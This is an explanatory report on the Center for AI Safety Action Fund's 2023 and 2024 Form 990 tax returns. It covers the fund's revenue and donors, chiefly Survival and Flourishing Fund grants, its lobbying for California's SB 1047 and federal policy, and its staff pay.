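# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's Form 990 Returns from 2023 Onward

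## The organization and the returns it has filed

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that advocates for federal and state policies on the dangers of artificial intelligence. It was established in July 2023 as the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a charity concerned with the same dangers. Like most tax-exempt organizations in the United States, CAIS AF must file an annual Form 990 return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reporting its income, spending, pay and governance. These returns are open to the public, and those for 2023 and 2024 are available so far.

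In both returns, which the data sites Intellispect and Siviq reproduce, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) gives its mission as promoting policies "that reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence." The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself in nearly the same words in its website's terms of use. On its own website, CAIS AF gives priority to keeping US leadership in AI and guarding against AI-related threats to national security, neither of which appears in the mission line of the returns.

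### Why a charity has a separate lobbying arm

CAIS and CAIS AF are both tax-exempt under section 501(c) of the US tax code. CAIS is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities, and CAIS AF is a 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" organizations. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) generally aren't deductible, but the organization may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its exempt purpose.

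The limit on charities is vaguer than one might expect. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress, explains that the default rule allows lobbying to be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities and attaches no number to the phrase. Courts have accepted lobbying at 5 to 20 percent of a charity's spending, but they also weigh how much time the charity gives to it and how central it is to the charity's purpose. A charity that dislikes this uncertainty can opt for arithmetic instead. It may then spend on lobbying, free of tax, 20 percent of its first $500,000 of yearly outlays, 15 percent of the second $500,000, 10 percent of the third and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in all. For a charity with yearly spending E of at least $1.5 million, that works out as:

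allowance = $225,000 + 5% × (E − $1,500,000), but never more than $1,000,000

A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, and the allowance stops growing once total spending reaches $17 million. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public rather than to officials. A charity that overspends pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. It loses its tax exemption if its lobbying spending, measured over about four years, is normally more than one and a half times its allowance.

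The 2024 return gives some idea of how much these limits would have mattered. CAIS AF spent $2.4 million that year, including about half a million dollars in fees to outside lobbyists. A charity with the same budget would have had a lobbying allowance of roughly $270,000. A charity spending $10 million, which is close to CAIS's revenue for the year, could have paid those fees within its allowance, but would have had only about $150,000 left for all other lobbying, including its own staff's. CAIS might therefore have just managed to do the 2024 work itself if it did little other lobbying, but it would have had almost no room to expand that work.

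Charities have long been paired with lobbying organizations, an arrangement the Supreme Court described with approval in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). The IRS had refused charity status to a group because lobbying would make up a substantial part of its work, and the group argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidize the speech through the tax system and had not stopped anyone from speaking. As Chung recounts, the Court pointed out that the group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and set up a separate 501(c)(3) to receive deductible gifts for the rest of its work.

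Another reason for a charity to create the second organization early is that, according to the IRS, an organization that loses its 501(c)(3) status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4). CAIS was still young when its affiliate appeared. The earliest CAIS return listed by Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, is for 2022.

A new 501(c)(4) has to notify the IRS of its plans on Form 8976, a short form, and can also apply for formal recognition of its exemption. In the 2023 return, CAIS AF described itself as still in its early stages and "focusing on obtaining 501(c)(4) status," along with finding money and starting its programs. The 2024 return doesn't include that language, and a note to the accounts lists CAIS AF as exempt under section 501(c)(4) and the matching provision of California law. The program description in that return instead mentions SB 1047, a California bill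 that CAIS AF co-sponsored.

A 501(c)(4) can have lobbying for legislation as its main activity, or even its only one, but its main activity cannot be supporting or opposing candidates. CAIS AF reported on its 2024 return that it had not engaged in political campaign activity.

### What Form 990 contains and where to find it

Form 990 is an information return. Its main purpose is to show the IRS and the public how an exempt organization gets and uses its money, rather than to calculate tax. The core form has a statement of revenue, a breakdown of expenses by type, a balance sheet, a list of officers and directors with their pay, and many yes-or-no questions about governance. Schedules provide more detail. CAIS AF's return for 2024 includes Schedule B, which covers large contributions (the public version omits donor names); Schedule D, which reconciles the return with the audited accounts;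 Schedule J, which covers executive pay; and Schedule O, which contains written explanations.

The safest way to look up CAIS AF's returns is by its employer identification number (EIN), 93-2442608, which the IRS assigns. When searching by name, it is easy to open a return from CAIS (EIN 88-1751310) by mistake, because CAIS AF's name contains CAIS's full name.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, runs Nonprofit Explorer, a free database that draws on IRS data for returns processed since 2012. The address of each organization's page ends in its EIN without the hyphen. The database may miss amended returns, according to a note on ProPublica's page for an unrelated 501(c)(4), *Case Action Fund*. The IRS's Tax Exempt Organization Search also accepts an EIN. It offers returns filed since January 2018, according to the IRS's *Copies of EO returns available*.

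The IRS also publishes electronically filed returns in bulk, as data files sorted by year and month. Commercial sites use this kind of data. Siviq's page for CAIS AF shows the fields with the IRS's labels, so a reader can trace each figure to a line of the form. Each Form 990 repeats the previous year's totals in a comparison column, and the 2023 column in CAIS AF's second return matches the first return to the dollar.

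The public also has a right to inspect an exempt organization's returns at its principal office during business hours, or to request copies in writing for a reasonable fee, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns*. CAIS AF states in its 2024 return that it supplies documents on written request.

### The returns so far

Form 990 is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after an organization's accounting year ends. CAIS AF uses the calendar year, so its return is due on 15 May. An organization can get an automatic six-month extension by filing Form 8868, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. If the 15th falls on a weekend or holiday, the IRS accepts returns through the next business day.

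CAIS AF used the full filing extension for its 2023 and 2024 returns. The IRS received the 2023 return on 15 November 2024, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* page, and the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* table lists that day as the extended deadline for that tax year. Varun Krovi, the executive director, signed the 2024 return on Monday, 17 November 2025, which was also the last day allowed because the 15th fell on a Saturday.

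This is not irregular, but it means the returns are filed long after the activities they cover. Money that CAIS AF spent in January 2024 did not appear in a return until twenty-two months later. CAIS AF signed the return covering its work on SB 1047 more than thirteen months after California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

With the extension, the 2025 return was due by 16 November 2026, the date TaxAct's *e-Filing* guide gives for all calendar-year filers. No copy was publicly available in early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the return was late. The IRS adds new filings to its search tool once a month, and Candid's *Where can I find an organization's Form 990 or 990-PF?* says a return can take a year to 18 months from the end of the fiscal year to appear online. The 2025 return might therefore not appear until the middle of 2027. Cause IQ posted figures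 from the first return sooner, on 9 January 2025, about eight weeks after the IRS received it. At that pace, a return filed on the 16 November deadline would appear in January 2027.

The main totals from the two public returns are as follows.

| | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Surplus for the year | $579,731 | $1,182,391 |
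| Net assets at year-end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes. CAIS AF started with nothing, so its net assets at the end of 2023 equal its first surplus, and its net assets at the end of 2024 equal the sum of its first two surpluses. At the end of 2024, it had $1,887,441 in cash, which was almost everything it owned, and $128,405 in unpaid bills and accrued expenses. Its net assets would have covered just under nine months of spending at the 2024 rate.

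CAIS AF's audited accounts for 2024 report revenue of $3,675,951 and expenses of $2,493,560, each $98,798 more than on its Form 990. The difference is the value of donated services and facilities, which the accounts count as both revenue and an expense, and which Form 990 leaves out.

The growth between the two columns means little, because the first return covers less than six months and CAIS AF had little organization in place to spend money until it hired its executive director in September 2023. Siviq calculates a 398 percent rise in revenue and a 1,621 percent rise in expenses, and ranks CAIS AF's revenue growth above that of 96 percent of similar nonprofits. If the 2023 figures are doubled to approximate a full year, revenue in 2024 was about two and a half times as high, and expenses a little under nine times. Even this adjustment is rough, because a new organization tends to collect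 its first gifts before it has staff to pay, so the few months of 2023 are probably a poor guide to a normal year. The first comparison between two full years will be 2024 against 2025.

In 2024, its first full year, CAIS AF took in about 35% as much revenue as the charity CAIS, which took in $10,235,085.

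## Revenue and the donors behind it

Contributions made up all of CAIS AF's 2023 revenue of $718,870. In 2024 they came to $3,532,366, nearly 99 percent of revenue, and the remaining $44,787 was investment income.

Form 990 has separate lines for membership dues, government grants, fundraising events and money from related organizations, followed by a line for all other gifts. In the 2024 data that Siviq reproduces, CAIS AF reported all its contributions on that last line. It reported no program fees. Its investment income was probably bank interest, since it owned no securities and the income was about 3.6 percent of the average of its opening and closing cash.

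CAIS AF spent $25,176 on fundraising in 2024, less than one cent for each dollar it raised, and hired no professional fundraisers. An organization that relied on thousands of small gifts would find that hard to do, which suggests that CAIS AF relied on a few large donors. Funders' own grant lists also suggest this.

### Schedule B and the missing names

Schedule B, the list of large contributors, generally covers anyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. CAIS AF said on its 2024 return that it had to complete the schedule, so it had at least one such donor. In the public data, the fields for the donor's name, address and amount all contain "RESTRICTED."

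Federal law keeps contributors' names and addresses out of the public copy of the return for most exempt organizations, including charities. The main exceptions are private foundations and political organizations. The IRS's instructions for Schedule B treat contribution amounts as public unless they would identify the donor, but the bulk data omit them. A reader who asked CAIS AF for its copy of the return might therefore learn the sizes of its largest gifts, but not who gave them.

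The IRS probably doesn't have the names either. Until 2018, a 501(c)(4) had to give them to the agency, though the public never saw them. The IRS dropped the requirement that year, but a federal court in Montana reversed the change in 2019 because the agency had skipped the public comment period. The Treasury Department then held one and made the change final in May 2020. A 501(c)(4) must still report the amount of each large gift and keep a record of the donors' names in case the IRS asks for them, but it no longer has to put the names on its return. The Treasury argued that the IRS didn't need the names to administer the tax law and that collecting them risked leaks. Opponents said the government was giving up a way to spot foreign money in politics. CAIS AF dates from 2023, so the rule has applied to every return it has filed.

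### Grants from Jaan Tallinn

The publicly known donor names come from funders' own disclosures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and publishes the recipients and amounts. CAIS AF appears on its lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Most of these grants come from SFF's S-Process. A panel of "Recommenders" estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how much weight to give each panelist, and software turns these judgments into grant sizes, which Tallinn can still adjust. SFF says the method is designed to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, rather than projects that all of them are, so a large recommendation is not a sign of consensus.

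Applicants can also get money before a round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people have budgets, which Tallinn funds, for quick "speculation grants." SFF later subtracts the advance from whatever the round recommends. If an organization has already received Y and the round recommends Z, then:

further payment = Z − Y, or nothing if Y is larger than Z

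In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed recommendations for CAIS AF totaling $420,000, but a speculation grant of $600,000, CAIS AF's first grant, replaced them. Speculation grants are advances, and an organization never has to return one that exceeds the recommendation.

SFF added a second channel in 2024, the Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients itself instead of taking applications. Tallinn and two SFF advisers discuss possible grants with a few anonymous voters, who approve or reject them. SFF lists two $1,000,000 grants from this committee for 2024, one to CAIS AF and one to CAIS, both for general support. Some secondary accounts mention only the grant to CAIS AF, and others only the grant to CAIS.

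The published sums for CAIS AF are as follows.

| SFF list | Recommended | Paid in advance | Left to pay after the round | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $420,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| 2024 round | $1,621,000 | $1,120,000 | $501,000 | $1,621,000 |
| 2024 Initiative Committee | n/a | n/a | n/a | $1,000,000 |
| 2025 round | $772,000 | $285,000 | $487,000 | $772,000 |

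The total is just under $4 million over three years. The 2024 figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and was the largest recommendation of that round, ahead of $1,146,000 for CAIS. The six Recommenders on the main panel accounted for about 93 percent of that amount. A panel focused on freedom added $42,000, and one focused on fairness added nothing.

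### How much of the revenue these grants explain

CAIS AF appears to have received SFF's $600,000 in speculation grants in 2023, since SFF published its results before the end of that year and described the grants as money it had already distributed. If so, the $600,000 was about 83 percent of CAIS AF's revenue for the year, and everyone else together gave $118,870.

For 2024, the recommendation from the round and the Initiative Committee's grant total $2,621,000, which would be about 74 percent of that year's contributions if Tallinn paid all of it by 31 December. The lists don't show whether he did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that some recommended grants might fall through if they proved "logistically difficult or time-consuming" to finalize. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), SFF planned to distribute the money by the end of October,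 but when it announced the results, it still had about $15 million of the round's $19 million to pay out.

SFF counted the speculation grants as already distributed when it announced the 2024 results, and CAIS AF's $1,120,000 advance could not have arrived in 2023 because that year's revenue was too small to include it. The advance and the Initiative Committee's $1 million total $2,120,000, or 60 percent of 2024 contributions. The timing of the last $501,000 is uncertain, and it is also possible that the committee approved its grant in 2024 but Tallinn paid it later.

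CAIS AF uses accrual accounting, so it would count a firm promise of money as revenue immediately and list the unpaid part as a pledge receivable. Its balance sheet listed no pledges receivable at the end of 2024, so either the $501,000 had arrived by then, or it isn't in the 2024 revenue and should appear in the 2025 return. The best estimate is therefore that Tallinn supplied 60 to 74 percent of the contributions in 2024 and that other donors gave $0.9 million to $1.4 million.

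Even an unredacted Schedule B, such as the IRS's copy of an older-style return, might have named an intermediary instead of Tallinn. SFF makes most speculation grants through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts, and some through a company, Survival and Flourishing Corp. SFF listed CAIS AF's 2023 grant under the company.

### Other possible donors

No other funder has a confirmed grant to CAIS AF of comparable size. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, helped finance SFF's 2023 round but gave CAIS AF nothing through it. Press coverage often mentions Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* names it as a funder of CAIS, but that does not show that it funded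 CAIS AF, the charity's lobbying affiliate.

If the missing donors are institutions, their own tax filings should show the grants. A nonprofit that gives more than $5,000 to another US organization normally has to name the recipient in Schedule I of its Form 990, and a private foundation lists its grants in Form 990-PF. Searching those filings for CAIS AF's EIN could identify the sources of more of the money. The search would not find gifts made directly by individuals, who don't have to report them publicly.

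SFF has also suggested that other donors give CAIS AF more. After each round, it estimates what the panel would have recommended with a bigger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that CAIS AF would have received another $140,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, or $290,000 if it had been $10 million larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists $90,000 for an extra $5 million and $840,000 for an extra $15 million. Only two organizations had a higher figure in the $15 million scenario. It is unclear whether any donors acted on these suggestions.

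### Reserves and the 2025 grant

CAIS AF held $1.76 million at the end of 2024, and donors had placed no restrictions on any of it. This was enough for almost nine months of spending at that year's rate of about $200,000 a month.

That cushion matters because support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to have fallen. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $772,000 for CAIS AF, less than a third of what SFF listed for 2024. However, the Initiative Committee's published list stops at 2024, so it may omit a later grant. None of the $772,000 depended on CAIS AF raising matching funds, a condition SFF attached to many other grants that year.

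At the 2024 rate of spending, $772,000 lasts a little under four months. Together with the reserves, it would have carried CAIS AF through 2025 with very little to spare, or not quite as far if some of the $285,000 advance had already arrived in 2024. To keep spending at that rate without drawing on its reserves, CAIS AF needed more than $1.6 million from other sources in 2025. The 2025 return will show whether it found the money or cut back. SFF expected to announce recommendations from its main 2026 round in September 2026, and any grant from that round will appear in the 2026 return at the earliest.

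### The argument over billionaire funding

This dependence on one wealthy donor drew criticism before CAIS AF had filed any return. In February 2024, Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* covered CAIS and the similarly named but unconnected Center for AI Policy, which had both just registered their first lobbyists. The article traced their money to Open Philanthropy and to Lightspeed Grants, a program that Tallinn backed, and described both funders as having close ties to the AI industry. Critics told Politico that the groups' campaign was "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition." They argued that talk of extinction makes it harder for small AI firms to enter the market and distracts from problems such as job losses and discrimination. Nathan Calvin, CAIS AF's senior policy counsel, replied that the risks remained neglected and were "in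 danger of being outpaced by the rapid rate of AI development."

In the reply, Calvin defends the cause but does not address the question about money. The critics were right in substance about the money, though the details for CAIS AF differ from those in the article. Lightspeed recommended only $22,125 for CAIS AF, and the $600,000 speculation grant absorbed that amount. The larger sum also came from Tallinn, so the program's name matters little. Tallinn does have a stake in the industry, having invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021.

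The "smokescreen" part is much weaker. A donor's investments can give a reason for suspicion, but they don't show what the recipient did with the money. CAIS AF was already co-sponsoring SB 1047, introduced earlier that month, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The bill is hard to see as an attempt to head off regulation or to burden small firms. The complaint about neglected problems is a disagreement over priorities that tax returns can't settle.

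### Should AI safety groups name their donors?

By 2026 the argument had moved from who the donors were to whether groups like the Action Fund should name them at all. It centered on another 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and sends money to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections but must name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that when the money passes through a 501(c)(4), the public sees only that group's name. Anthropic had announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action but barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. So at least $5.5 million that the group had passed to super PACs must have come from donors the public couldn't identify. Transformer found this awkward for a group whose top policy issue is "Accountability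 and Transparency."

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is standard in Washington generally, but Transformer contrasted Public First Action with Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC on the other side, which names its donors but also funds a 501(c)(4) that doesn't.

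The sums soon grew. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which leaves about $60 million from other donors. Brad Carson, the group's leader, identified some of these donors only by employer, including staff at OpenAI and Google, in an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By October, Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) was calling AI safety PACs "a major funding force" in the midterm elections.

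At least through 2024, CAIS AF wasn't passing anonymous money to super PACs, since it reported no campaign activity and no grants to other organizations that year. Transformer's argument mostly doesn't apply to groups like CAIS AF. It accepts that advocacy on issues "arguably does not have a vital need for funding transparency" and objects when the money reaches elections.

A broader case for disclosure would also cover CAIS AF. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats lobbying as a continuation of election spending, another way for wealthy interests to shape policy once candidates are in office. The report focuses on AI companies and their investors, whose political gifts it puts at more than $180 million before the midterms. But if it matters who pays for lobbying, it also matters for safety groups such as CAIS AF, which exists largely to lobby. Most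 of CAIS AF's money is traceable only because SFF chooses to publish its grants, much as the public learned of Anthropic's gift to Public First Action from Anthropic.

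## Spending on lobbying, SB 1047 and federal policy

In 2024, CAIS AF spent $1,743,249 on lobbyists, lawyers and other outside contractors. This was almost three quarters of its budget and about three times what it spent on its own staff. It had almost no such costs in 2023. Intellispect's copy of that year's return lists $16,415 in legal fees and nothing for outside lobbyists.

| Expense | 2023 (from July) | 2024 | Share of 2024 |
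|---|---|---|---|
| Other outside fees | $0 | $765,098 | 32% |
| Staff pay and benefits | $106,636 | $570,202 | 24% |
| Outside lobbying fees | $0 | $501,237 | 21% |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 | 20% |
| Everything else | $16,088 | $81,311 | 3% |
| Total | $139,139 | $2,394,762 | 100% |

"Other outside fees" covers services that have no line of their own on the form, such as consulting or public relations. CAIS AF classed 94 percent of these fees as program spending.

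CAIS AF also counted 95 percent of its legal fees as program expenses, which is more surprising. A young nonprofit's legal bills for contracts and compliance normally count as management costs, but CAIS AF put only $22,273 of its legal fees in that category. Most of the legal work must have been for its programs and may have included drafting legislation, though the return gives no details.

In the data on Siviq, CAIS AF entered nothing for travel or conferences and only $164 for advertising, although its program description mentions workshops and conferences. It spent $23,799 on mileage and parking. If it held large events or ran an ad campaign in 2024, the cost is probably included in the contractors' fees, or someone else paid.

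### Why the return has no total for lobbying

CAIS AF spent at least $501,237 on lobbying, the amount it paid in outside lobbying fees. That figure excludes the time its employees spent lobbying, which is part of salaries, and some of the legal and other fees may also have paid for work that supported lobbying. Program spending totaled $2,265,597, so lobbying could have been anywhere from 21 to 95 percent of the budget. Outside lobbying fees plus the whole payroll come to $1.07 million, or 45 percent of the budget, but the payroll also covers research and administration.

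CAIS AF didn't have to complete Schedule C, the attachment for political and lobbying activity, where a lobbying total would most naturally appear. The IRS's *Instructions for 990 Schedule C* require a 501(c)(4) to fill in the lobbying section only if it received membership dues or similar payments and answered "Yes" to a question about the proxy tax. CAIS AF reported no dues and answered "No." The proxy tax exists because businesses can often deduct dues but can't deduct lobbying costs. A group that spends members' dues on lobbying must generally either tell members how much they can't deduct or pay the tax itself.

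A charity like CAIS has to report its lobbying spending on Schedule C, but its lobbying affiliate does not. The IRS kept the same rule for 2025, so the affiliate's next return is unlikely to contain a lobbying total either.

Schedule C also covers election campaign activity, which doesn't include lobbying for a bill. The IRS's *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities* (2024), that year's version of the schedule, requires a 501(c)(4) to complete the campaign section if it answered "Yes" to a question about such activity on the main form. CAIS AF answered "No."

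That answer is CAIS AF's own, but it can be checked against election records. The Federal Election Commission publishes spending on federal races, and California publishes spending on state races in its Cal-Access database. Reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), the federal law that requires lobbying organizations to register, provide another check. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), each registered organization must report its political contributions twice a year. The reports cover contributions totaling $200 or more to a federal candidate, party committee or leadership PAC (a fund that a politician uses to support other candidates), but not gifts to state or local candidates. Individual lobbyists file these reports too, so a search might turn up an employee's personal donation, which would not contradict the "No."

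### SB 1047 and its cost

SB 1047 is the only bill CAIS AF names in its 2024 return. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. The bill would have required developers of these models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors.

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group rather than a legislator. Sponsors often help draft the bill, find witnesses and recruit supporters. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post in favor of the bill, says it "owes much of its specifics and support" to three co-sponsors: CAIS, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action. The post names CAIS, the charity, but CAIS AF reports on its own return that it co-sponsored the bill. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles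 advocacy groups, also lists the Action Fund as a co-sponsor. Any lobbying that CAIS did itself would count toward the charity's limit and belong on the charity's return.

SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. Amendments described in an earlier Assembly analysis would have added yearly outside audits from 2030. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. CAIS AF's work on SB 1047 may therefore have helped bring about a weaker law a year later, but a tax return could not establish that.

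CAIS AF did not separately report what it spent on its campaign for SB 1047. It described all its programs in a single entry, and the $2,265,597 cost given above also covers its federal advocacy, research and events. It made no grants in 2024, so it did not fund the other co-sponsors that way. The bill was pending for about eight months of the year and probably took up much of the staff's time, but any percentage would be a guess.

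Cal-Access is a better source for this, because it holds lobbying reports as well as election records. Organizations that hire lobbyists in California report each quarter how much they paid each lobbying firm and which bills they lobbied on. They don't have to divide the payments by bill, so the reports give an organization's total spending on California lobbying. CAIS AF's total for 2024 is probably close to what it spent lobbying for SB 1047, unless it was also working on other state bills.

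### Federal lobbying reports

Federal lobbying figures come out much sooner than tax returns. Registered organizations and lobbying firms must file Lobbying Disclosure Act reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter, with no extensions.

CAIS AF's federal registration took effect on 11 September 2023, the month it hired its executive director. It paid no lobbying firms that year, so its own staff presumably did any lobbying in late 2023.

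Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists CAIS AF's lobbying spending as $490,000 in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. These totals match the sum of the amounts in CAIS AF's own LDA reports and those of two firms it hired, Akin Gump and Michael Best. Secondary summaries of the reports give the following amounts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS AF's own reports | $270,000 | $310,000 |
| Akin Gump | $160,000 | none listed |
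| Michael Best | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Sum of all reports | $490,000 | $420,000 |
| CAIS AF's own figure minus the firms' fees | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Adding the reports together probably counts the firms' fees twice. U.S. House of Representatives guidance requires an organization with its own lobbyists to report all its lobbying expenses, including payments to outside firms, even though those firms file separate reports. The organization's figure should therefore be larger than its firms' fees, as CAIS AF's is in both years. If CAIS AF followed the guidance, it spent $270,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, not $490,000.

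The double count would also reverse the trend. The combined totals fall by 14 percent from 2024 to 2025, while CAIS AF's own figures rise by 15 percent.

On this reading, only about $50,000 of the 2024 figure was for CAIS AF's own staff and overhead. That seems low for an organization with a payroll of $570,202, but it is plausible if the staff spent most of the year on California, because the standard federal method leaves out state lobbying. The increase to $200,000 in 2025 would also make sense, since SB 1047 was over by then. The estimate is rough because filers round each quarter's total to the nearest $10,000, so the three sets of reports could together be off by as much as $60,000 over a year.

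If the firms' fees exceeded CAIS AF's own figure in any single quarter by more than rounding can explain, CAIS AF was leaving those fees out, and the higher totals would be more accurate.

Some organizations can instead choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, but they must then report all lobbying that meets that definition. CAIS AF probably did not use this method in 2024, because its reported total would have been at least the $501,237 it paid outside lobbyists.

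LDA reports must also describe the specific issues and bills involved, and name the chambers of Congress and federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted. They don't break down spending by issue, so the cost of any one federal campaign can't be determined from them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) lists its priorities on its website as making AI chips in the United States, securing computing power, preventing malicious use of AI, and US leadership in international cooperation on safe AI. According to Longterm Wiki, CAIS AF sent congressional offices 15 proposals in 2024 for putting AI safety measures into defense and general funding bills. Attaching measures to those bills is a common tactic, because Congress has to pass them every year and most stand-alone bills never get a vote.

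Akin Gump, one of CAIS AF's lobbying firms, had also been lobbying for OpenAI since 21 November 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023). The firm seems to have had both clients in 2024, the year OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047. This isn't evidence of a conflict of interest, because large lobbying firms often represent clients who disagree and Akin Gump's reported work for CAIS AF was federal. But the overlap does make the firm's fees a poor measure of how many people in Washington were committed to CAIS AF's cause.

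Readers can already find CAIS AF's federal lobbying spending for the first three quarters of 2026 in its LDA reports, which were due by 20 October. Its 2026 tax return may not be public until late 2027 or 2028.

### What the outside lobbying fees paid for

Akin Gump and Michael Best together reported $220,000 from CAIS AF in 2024. That leaves about $281,000 of the $501,237 on the tax return, or between $241,000 and $321,000 allowing for rounding.

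The most likely explanation is state lobbying for SB 1047, a major California bill that CAIS AF was co-sponsoring for most of the year. The firms' federal reports would not include that lobbying. If Cal-Access shows payments of around $281,000 to California lobbying firms in 2024, they account for the whole gap.

If the figure there were much smaller, the difference would need another explanation. CAIS AF might have hired firms to rally public support, which the LDA's definition of lobbying also leaves out, or it might have lobbied in other states. Akin Gump is a law firm, so CAIS AF could also have recorded its bills as legal fees. In that case, the lobbying line would include Michael Best's $60,000 but not Akin Gump's fees, and about $441,000 of it would be unexplained. Timing is less of a problem, because lobbying firms report income when they earn it and CAIS AF records expenses when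 it incurs them.

The federal reports also slightly raise the minimum estimate for all lobbying in 2024. Adding about $50,000 of in-house federal work to the outside lobbying fees gives about $550,000, or 23 percent of spending. This excludes any staff time spent lobbying in Sacramento.

### Large contractors and the "other" fees

On its Form 990 for 2024, CAIS AF reported that no independent contractor received more than $100,000. If that is right, it must have divided its $1.74 million in lobbying, legal and other fees among at least 17 contractors, even allowing for bills still unpaid at the end of the year. That is a lot for an organization with four employees, but it is possible.

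Akin Gump is harder to reconcile with the zero, since it reported about $160,000 in income from CAIS AF in 2024. The timing of CAIS AF's payments could explain the difference. The $100,000 threshold applies to payments made during the year, while the firm's LDA reports include income it had earned but not yet received. If CAIS AF owed Akin Gump a little over $60,000 of its $128,405 in unpaid bills and accrued expenses at year-end, the firm would have fallen below the threshold. The zero could also be an error on the form, which would not affect any of the totals.

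There is also no public breakdown of the $765,098 in other outside fees. The IRS instructs filers to list these fees on Schedule O, the schedule for written explanations, when they exceed 10 percent of total expenses, or about $239,000 for CAIS AF. CAIS AF ticked the box indicating that its Schedule O contained information about expenses, but the five Schedule O notes in Siviq's data are all about governance. The list may be missing only from Siviq's data, or CAIS AF may have left it out of the return. The quickest way to find out is to ask CAIS AF for a copy of the return.

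## Pay, staff and ties to the Center for AI Safety

CAIS AF spent $570,202 on its own staff in 2024, and a little over half of that went to Varun Krovi, the executive director. Only Krovi and Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, earned more than $100,000.

| Person | Role | Weekly hours in 2024 | 2023 pay | 2024 pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varun Krovi | Executive director | 40 | $80,208 | $293,975 |
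| Nathan Calvin | Senior policy counsel | 40 | not listed | $132,280 |
| Dan Hendrycks | President | 5 | $0 | $0 |

Krovi's rate of pay probably didn't rise much between 2023 and 2024. CAIS AF hired him in September 2023, and the $80,208 he was paid that year is about three and a half months of his 2024 salary of $274,168. The rest of his 2024 compensation was $10,972 in retirement or other deferred pay and $8,835 in untaxed benefits.

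Siviq ranks CAIS AF's top salary above those at 95 percent of 501(c)(4)s of roughly the same size, regardless of location or activity. CAIS is a closer comparison. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists about $321,000 for the charity's executive director in 2024, so Krovi earned roughly 8 percent less for running an organization with about a third of the revenue.

Calvin's $132,280, which may not cover a full year, consisted of $122,049 in salary and $10,231 in benefits. He was in the job by February 2024, when Politico quoted him, and later moved to Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice. Encode's *Nathan Calvin*, a staff biography, credits him with leading CAIS AF's work on the bill with Senator Wiener but gives no date for the move.

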